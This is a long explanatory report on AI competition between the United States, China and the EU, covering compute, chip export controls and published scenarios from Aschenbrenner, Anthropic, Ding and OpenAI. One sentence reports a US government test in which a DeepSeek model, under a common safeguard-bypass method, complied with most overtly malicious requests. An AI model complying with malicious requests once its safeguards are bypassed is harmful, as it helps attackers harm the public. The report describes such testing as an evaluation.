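# AI competition between the United States, China and the European Union: scenarios, lead times and a European third path

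## What the United States, China and the European Union bring to AI

States as well as companies now compete over artificial intelligence. American firms build most of the strongest AI models, and Chinese firms build their closest rivals. The European Union has few developers near the top, but a Dutch company makes a machine needed to mass-produce the best AI chips. Governments expect AI to affect military power, economic growth and scientific research. Since 2024, AI companies, think tanks and forecasters have written scenarios of how the competition could develop, based on a fairly small set of facts about models, chips, money and law.

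### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three months to perform them at 40% of their rated speed.

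Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment. A single use takes little computation, but serving a billion users takes a great deal. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute, meaning the chips and data centres that do the work, about evenly between serving its users and research, including training. Analysts measure compute by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts (GW), or by its performance, in equivalents of one H100 chip. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly ten times as much as two years earlier. That was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips.

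The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls over time. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites research that better algorithms halve it about every eight months, which leaves an eighth of the original amount after two years. Each advance of the frontier still takes far more compute, but a follower can later reach the same level with much less. A follower can also take shortcuts, such as training its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan reports that many people believe R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or talk at Silicon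 Valley parties.

### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, the American company that designed the H100, does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes them using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light of very short wavelength. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds these machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis whose figures are only a rough guide, gives TSMC 92% of leading-edge chip production and the two Korean firms about 88% of high-bandwidth memory.

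A shortage at any stage holds up the rest. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on new compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Spending more does not quickly increase the supply of chips, so for now, chips that go to one country are unavailable to others.

China cannot buy EUV machines, so its chipmaker SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet ones and exposes each wafer several times to draw finer lines than a single exposure allows. This works, but it adds steps and produces more defective chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, cites press reports that SMIC had raised the usable share of the Ascend AI chips it makes for Huawei from 20% to 40%. Volume remains the larger problem. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure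 could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

### American export controls since 2022

The United States has used this narrow supply chain to limit what China can buy. Some controls on chipmaking equipment go back to 2019, but the present system dates from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the best AI chips to China and made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip just under the limits, until BIS tightened them a year later. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Rhodium Group notes that the press had reported this plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory.

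US export controls depend on allies, who have only partly cooperated. As of early 2025, the Netherlands and Japan had restricted spare parts and upgrades for chipmaking machines but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. The December 2024 rules asserted US jurisdiction over chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain even one US chip, but exempted exports from partner countries including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany.

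In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which put the whole world under a licensing system for advanced chips. Eighteen countries in the first tier kept free access. All other countries except those in the third tier could buy chips within caps and under security conditions. The third tier, made up of China and other countries under US arms embargoes, faced an effective ban. The framework also covered the parameters of closed frontier models and required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. It split the EU's single market, with ten member states, including France and Germany, in the first tier and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the second.

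The Trump administration never enforced the caps. It announced that decision in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the framework. That same month it announced a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The framework was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

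Policy towards China has since both loosened and tightened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, replaced the presumption that the agency would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. A seller may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips first.

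The November 2026 rule, by contrast, closed a gap in the earlier controls, which had let Chinese companies rent in third countries the chips they could not import. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer has. BIS also extended its licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Beijing called the controls "economic coercion" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

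Washington's past decisions on chip exports matter as much to European buyers as its current rules. American chips now reach most of Europe freely, but seventeen of the EU's twenty-seven member states came within days of having their purchases capped by an administrative decision in Washington, in which they had no vote.

### What each power holds in late 2026

The United States has most of the compute and most of the money. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world total, and Google alone holds about a quarter, some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited in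 the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). Those figures exclude Chinese state spending, which by one estimate totalled $900 billion over a decade across AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do between them.

China is stronger than the United States in AI researchers and electricity supply. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China also receives nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, though patent counts are a better measure of effort than of quality. It generates twice as much electricity as the United States, where some states have resisted new data centres because of worries about living costs, jobs and the environment. China also dominates the market for critical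 minerals that Nvidia's chips require, so each country can restrict supplies the other needs.

How much compute China has depends heavily on the measure.

| What the count covers | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, in gigawatts | 11.5% |
| The same chips, in H100-equivalents | about 5% |
| The same, plus a median estimate of smuggled chips | about 8% |
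| All chips that have ended up in China since 2022, by computing power | about 10% |

The first two rows describe the same hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains that Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Together, the two percentages imply that a gigawatt of Chinese capacity does about two-fifths of the computing of a gigawatt elsewhere. Gigawatts are useful for planning power grids, but H100-equivalents are a better measure of how strong a model China can train or how many users it can serve. They overstate China's capacity a little if Huawei's chips run below their rated speed in real use.

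The third row adds 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate, to the roughly one million that Chinese companies had bought openly by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's range for smuggling puts the share between 6% and 13%. None of the first three rows includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, a trade the November rule is meant to stop. Even so, the order of magnitude is clear. OpenAI used more compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies had legally bought. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

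The figures for Europe are less certain. Europe 2031, a scenario project that argues for a large European build-out, puts Europe's share at around 5% and expects 2.3 GW by the end of 2026. It added up publicly known data centres and counted Norway and the United Kingdom as part of Europe. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, puts the share of the entire world outside the United States and China at only about 2%, while Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone puts it at 18%. Europe produces a quarter of world economic output but has a much smaller share of compute on any of these figures. Its data centres use the same American hardware as those in the United States, so the choice of measure makes no difference here.

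ASML gives the EU a place in the supply chain that no one else can currently fill. The EU market is also large enough that American and Chinese developers want to sell there. The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's best-known model developer is Mistral, in Paris, but it has no company on the scale of the five American cloud providers.

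### What a scenario can show

Most of the scenarios involve AI well beyond today's. AI-automated research is the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, counts it as achieved once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Recent American documents, however, may use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. For example, BIS (2026) announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning ordinary AI chips.

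A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it is a forecast only if it comes with a probability. Adding detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, there is an 11% chance that all ten will happen. The detail is still useful because readers can find the step they doubt and argue about it.

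The simplest scenarios tell one story from start to finish, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Others have two branches and argue for a policy. *Europe 2031* has one branch in which Europe keeps its present course and another in which it looks back on a successful change. The second branch assumes that Europe sets out to triple its share of compute by 2031 and succeeds, then describes what that would take. It does not test whether the change would work, so the difference between the branches reflects a belief about what the policy could achieve.

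The Centre for Future Generations built a set of scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI automates AI research and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The team started with all 512 combinations of answers, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Using several scenarios guards against fixing on one story, but the number of scenarios of a given type does not indicate how likely that type is. For example, the team left out scenarios with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, though it said such scenarios are not unlikely.

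The earliest of the main works are *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April, and the Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* later in the year. *Europe 2031* came out in May 2026 and *AI 2040* in July.

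## The case for securing a long American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for a long American lead in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more detailed case in May 2026. Both want democracies to be well ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power. Aschenbrenner worried most about losing that lead through stolen secrets, while Anthropic worries most about chips.

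### Aschenbrenner's argument from military power

Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best humans. A country that had them could do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of decades in military technology. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

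He thinks the advantage could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. The Gulf War shows the value of a decades-long lead in weapons. But whether a two-year lead in AI would produce such an advantage depends on how fast armies can build, test and learn to use what the AI invents.

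Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safer, for instance by stopping for six months to check that its systems are under control, while a country two months ahead would have no such margin. He doubts that a treaty between near-equals would last, since either side could gain a decisive edge by secretly starting a crash programme. He therefore argues that the United States should first make sure of winning and then offer China a deal, in which China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

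In his view, China could still catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which he thought China could afford. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest data centres, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but their security was so weak that China could steal the algorithms or the finished models. His most urgent demand was therefore much tighter security at the AI companies.

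Aschenbrenner's forecast about chips has held up poorly. He called the number of chips China could make a critical open question. Chip production has since become a binding constraint, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. The danger of theft does not depend on the chip forecast.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the thesis. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it, and according to Aalborg University, which teaches the chapter, the fund later managed over $1.5 billion. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that talk of national survival helps create the dangerous race it is supposed to describe. This objection also applies to Anthropic's paper.

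### Anthropic's five premises

In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. Models still improve predictably with more compute and data, and AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Anthropic's main evidence that progress has sped up is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

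Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, mocks the date in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that such AI would come in 2026 or 2027, and Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. But Amodei's forecast is consistent with the 2028 date, since AI that arrives in 2026 or 2027 will exist by 2028. Progress since May also favours Anthropic's date. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

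The paper's second premise is that whichever political system produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. A leading China could use AI for these purposes at home and sell the systems abroad. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are careless about safety. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

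This premise is the weakest of the five. The EU has no developer to match the American leaders, yet its AI Act binds American and Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers also don't keep control of a model's values, at least if the weights are open. The American company Perplexity, for example, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect Chinese technology to make other countries authoritarian.

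The premise holds up better when narrowed to models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. Whoever first has such a model decides who else may use it, and can attack or defend with it for some months before rivals have one. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built something like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access. Ding grants that this argument has "some validity", because Chinese rules might oblige a company to report software flaws to the government, though it is unclear whom the rules cover.

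The third premise is that compute determines who gets there first. Most past gains in AI came from using more of it, and researchers also need it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Once models do much of the research, adding compute will be like adding researchers, so a lead in chips will become a lead in the rest of AI development. Some observers expect scarcity to push Chinese companies to find cleverer methods, but Anthropic says that their innovations have so far not made up for the shortage and that the companies' own executives name compute as their main constraint.

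Writing for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. More compute also lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and armed forces. If Parrack is right, China could match the best American model and still have far fewer copies of it at work.

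Anthropic has to explain why Chinese models are only months behind if compute is so important. Its fourth premise is that Chinese companies get round the shortage with smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation of American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls their talent world-class but says compute constraints limit their ability to keep up. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was more cautious about the role of distillation in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a summer 2026 podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. She said distillation helps Chinese researchers, but they would have very capable models even without it.

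The last premise is that closing these channels could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the paper gives no calculation for this. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, came closest to giving one on the same podcast, where he put the present lead at six to nine months and the lead without distillation at around 18. If so, distillation alone shortens the lead by 9 to 12 months, at least half of what it would otherwise be. He did not explain how he arrived at these estimates. A company that sells access to its models is well placed to detect distillation, but it cannot easily tell how good its rivals would be without it.

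Chhabra made a more modest argument for export controls. When he was asked whether they had failed, given how close China is, he said the right comparison is with a world without controls, where he thought China might well be ahead. This argument is easier to defend than a claim about a particular number of months, because it requires only that the controls slow China down.

### Two versions of 2028

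Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption (who uses them best at home), global distribution (whose AI the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). It calls resilience important but does not develop it. It also avoids calling the contest a race, because it sees no point at which one side wins for good.

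| Front | The United States has a long lead | China stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption | AI transforms American industries such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity | Beijing puts slightly weaker models to work faster, in the economy and the armed forces |
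| Global distribution | The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell only to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, above all in poorer countries, because they are cheap and good enough |

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes and paid for enforcement. When American companies release new models in 2028, China does not get similar capabilities until 2029 or 2030. A lead of that length would have kept hacking abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's out of Chinese hands until between April 2027 and April 2028. Governments and companies in the United States and allied countries could have used that time to repair their software. If AI research is speeding up, each month of lead contains more progress than the one before, so an 18-month lead in 2028 would be worth more than one today.

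Anthropic expects such a lead to reinforce itself. Other countries would want to work with the leader, which would enlarge the market for American AI and the group of states that sets AI norms, and scientists would move to where the best work is. The United States could then press Beijing on AI governance and trade. Stefan Bauschard, an American critic, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to Amodei's September claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world by asking on which capabilities a country would lead, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

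In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese companies meet domestic demand with American chips, which frees older Chinese chips for export. Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in most countries, and democracies gain no security advantage from having developed the technology first.

Anthropic's introduction describes this second future as one in which Chinese companies catch up and even overtake America, but the scenario itself leaves them a few months behind. Since the company puts today's American lead at "at least several months", the gap between models in its bad scenario is close to the present one. The difference by 2028 is that China uses and sells AI better. This fits poorly with Anthropic's view that intelligence is the most important front. It also fits poorly with its three policy proposals, two of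 which aim mainly at the gap between models: closing the loopholes in chip and equipment controls, and punishing and preventing distillation. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

### Futures that the two scenarios leave out

Anthropic pairs tight controls with a long American lead, and loose controls with a close contest. The other two combinations are also possible. China might fall behind even under looser controls, for instance if American companies bought most of the limited chip supply, or if AI-automated research took off first in the United States.

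A more serious problem is that China could keep up even if controls tightened. Its engineers could learn from published research and open-weight models, and falling compute requirements would help them reach today's level with fewer chips. They could also steal a finished model, the danger that Aschenbrenner put first and that none of Anthropic's three proposals addresses directly. The United States would then be in the close contest that both he and Anthropic consider most dangerous, despite having paid for controls meant to prevent it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from 2025, estimates the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars and also counts China's retaliatory bans on critical minerals among the harms. Washington would also have less bargaining power, since it could not threaten to withhold chips that China no longer buys.

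Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the controls have time to backfire. China could build its own advanced chip industry, and suppliers could reorganise so that future American controls no longer reach them. A few months' advantage in 2028 would matter little by comparison. He also doubts that the world will have to choose between one American AI and one Chinese AI, because Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

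China does little in either scenario to resist falling behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and improve the prospects for safety talks, whereas Aschenbrenner warned that the incentives to strike first would initially be "tremendous". In the Cairo Review essay's example, Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI on chips made there.

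A big lead doesn't guarantee a deal either. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that binds both sides. On this view, American strength still helps, but only if the United States is willing to bargain away some of its lead.

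### Whose lead it would be

Anthropic writes that "democracies" must lead, but describes a world in which every company at the frontier is American. American leadership can stand in for democratic leadership only if Washington and its allies want the same things. The Biden administration's chip framework of January 2025 would have capped purchases by seventeen EU member states, all of them democracies. Even American companies cannot count on Washington's permission to deploy their models, and customers abroad have no say in such decisions. Colin Kahl, the host of the Stanford podcast, noted that the Trump administration has acted to hold back the deployment of Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable models.

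The paper discusses Europe only as a supplier. It lists the Netherlands among the democracies whose companies made advanced chips possible, and names ASML as one of those companies. It does not discuss the EU as a regulator, a market or a developer of AI. Yet Anthropic's proposal to stop the servicing of China's existing chipmaking machines depends on Dutch cooperation. The Netherlands still let ASML do this work in early 2025.

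In the first scenario, a European hospital or bank could be using the models of 2028 a year or two before its Chinese counterparts, but it would be renting them from an American company under American export law. Anthropic urges Washington to lock in "trusted American infrastructure" abroad now, before Chinese suppliers arrive. For a European government, that means choosing a dependency early, while it can still bargain over the terms. Students in Aalborg University's course consider whether Denmark should align fully with the United States, pursue European autonomy or look for something in between.

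### The company's commercial interest

All three of Anthropic's proposals would help its business. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and export promotion widens its market. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) calls Anthropic's paper a lobbying document on these grounds. It cites an analysis in which output from Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, so cheap Chinese models threaten the company. The prices and the incentive are real, although the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has its own reasons to discredit export controls.

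Amodei had already answered the charge in September 2025. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), he denied trying to manipulate the chip market and said that Anthropic was applying the same policy at every layer of the technology. The company has also given up some revenue, though probably little compared with what the proposals could bring in. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse customers anywhere in the world if their majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions.

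People with no AI model to sell have reached similar conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, recommends preserving the American compute advantage for as long as possible, guarding secrets from Chinese spies and competing hard on applications. There are also commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, has opposed Amodei on China all year, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to check the figure of 12 to 24 months, though it does not make the company's argument wrong.

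Independent critics of the paper may be hard to find. Ding observes that many of the people best qualified to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to, and that those already there include several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. Chhabra himself coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China.

Chinese readers tend to notice Amodei's commercial motive but not his conviction. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, recalls explaining Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI and found it almost too simple to believe. Zhang thinks Amodei is sincere, and that Chinese researchers are growing angrier as they realise that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as grave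 as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, and the online response was overwhelmingly supportive. A handful of posts cannot show how most Chinese researchers feel, but trying to keep them behind could make some of them work harder.

### Amodei's turn towards a slower pace

In his September essay Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that they admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Puel (2026) presented the essay to French readers in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* and asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. He was changing it on speed but not on China, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's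 China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his remarks "hostile" and "groundless".

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and asked for safety talks with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". He believes the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If that is right, the United States would still need a deal with China even if its lead were 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range.

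## The case that widespread use matters more than the best model

Anthropic treats the quality of the best models as the most important front in the competition with China. Jeffrey Ding, a critic of its 2028 scenarios, puts widespread use first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain economic power from a major technology by using it throughout their economies over decades, and that inventing it first matters much less. If he is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would bring little benefit to a country whose hospitals, factories and offices were slow to use them.

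### How general-purpose technologies shift power

Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and AI looks like another. Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF's magazine, that Ding disputes a widely accepted theory that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by dominating the new, fast-growing industries of their time.

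If new industries drive the shift in power, the leading country should pull ahead early, while it still has a near-monopoly on the invention, and most of its extra growth should come from a few industries. Ding instead expects the gap to open late, once one country has spread the technology further than its rivals, and the growth to come from many industries at once.

Electricity shows why this can take so long. American power companies began selling it in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power in factories. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. That took new buildings and a generation of engineers who knew how to design them.

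Ding therefore looks at what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, universities, professional bodies and technical standards that give a country many competent engineers and connect them with industry. A few brilliant laboratories can make a country the first to invent something, but they can't rebuild thousands of factories by themselves.

### Japan and the computer

One of Ding's cases is the contest between Japan and the United States over computers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japanese companies sold about half the world's semiconductors by the end of the decade and excelled in computer hardware and consumer electronics. Under the theory Ding rejects, Japan should have become the leading economic power.

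It did not. Ding's explanation, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises it, is that Americans used computers more widely. The United States had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists, and companies outside the electronics industry could hire them. The benefits took a long time to show. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow could joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only around 1995, from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% for the next decade. Retailers and wholesalers, which bought computers rather than made them, contributed much of the increase.

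Japan's stagnation had other causes, although its timing fits the theory well. Land and share prices collapsed from 1990, banks carried bad loans for a decade, and the working-age population began to shrink in the mid-1990s. In 1986, the United States had also pressed Japan to open its market to foreign chips and stop selling its own below cost. These factors make it hard to say how much of the gap computers explain.

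The Japanese case also does not separate using a technology from leading in it. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American companies led in microprocessors, operating systems and packaged software. Someone who believes in the power of new industries can reply that the United States won because it led in the ones that mattered most. Ding does not rely only on Japan. His book combines several historical cases with statistical analysis, according to the Elliott School, where he teaches. But there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and each happened in different circumstances.

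The Japanese case shows that a country can lead in important technology industries and still fall behind. Europe would need evidence that a country can prosper while far from the frontier, which this case doesn't provide because the United States was never far from it.

Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* cites a 2023 paper in which he found China much worse at it than most accounts suggest. China is trying to change that with its AI+ policy, which aims to put AI into most of the economy. Ding's findings count against Anthropic's second scenario, in which Beijing makes up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster.

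### OpenAI's four futures

OpenAI also treats adoption as central, and looks only two years ahead. Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence and Investigations team describes four futures in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*. OpenAI published the piece in its policy newsletter, *The Prompt*, just before an issue on the first anniversary of DeepSeek's R1. That dates it to around January 2026, so its scenarios extend to about the start of 2028.

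The scenarios depend on whether the United States keeps adding compute quickly and on which country is better at getting its AI used at home and abroad.

| | The United States leads in adoption | China leads in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| American compute grows fast | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
| American compute growth slows | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

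In America's AI Century, the United States solves its infrastructure problems and takes a commanding lead in models and global use. In The US Standard, building slows in the United States and China gains compute, but Chinese models still lag, and other countries buy American AI because of trust, innovation and alliances. In China's AI+ World, the United States builds as fast as ever, but China wins customers through lower costs, customised models and large-scale deployment. Global AI with Chinese Characteristics requires the most to happen at once: relief from export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. China then leads in chips as well as models.

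DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, a Chinese summary that reproduces OpenAI's diagram of four possible futures, counts two in which China could win, both with China leading in adoption. In all four, the country ahead in adoption comes out ahead overall, and compute only affects how complete its victory is. But this result follows largely from how OpenAI drew the diagram. OpenAI counts global market share as part of adoption, and a country that supplies most of the world's AI has more or less won by definition.

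OpenAI's adoption axis also combines a country's own use of a technology with its share of the world market, which Ding's theory keeps separate. Ding looks at how widely a country uses a technology in its own economy, whoever made it. If a German manufacturer reorganised its plants around American AI, German productivity would rise, and Ding would count that as a gain for Germany. In OpenAI's diagram, where Europe appears only as a market for the United States and China to compete over, the same manufacturer would add to America's share of the world market.

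OpenAI names three signs to watch. The first is whether China makes big gains in its own compute, which would probably require technological breakthroughs it has not yet made. The second is market share by country and region, among consumers, companies and governments. The third is adoption inside the United States and China, the two largest markets. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's, which points to one of the two futures in the top row of the table, and adoption would decide which.

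OpenAI gives no probabilities for the scenarios. An unsigned commentary published with a repost of the piece puts "China's AI+ World" at 40%, "America's AI Century" at 25%, "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" at 20% and "The US Standard" at 15%. This implies a 65% chance that American compute continues to grow fast and a 60% chance that China leads in adoption. The commentary shows no calculation, and its case for China rests mainly on price-sensitive customers in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

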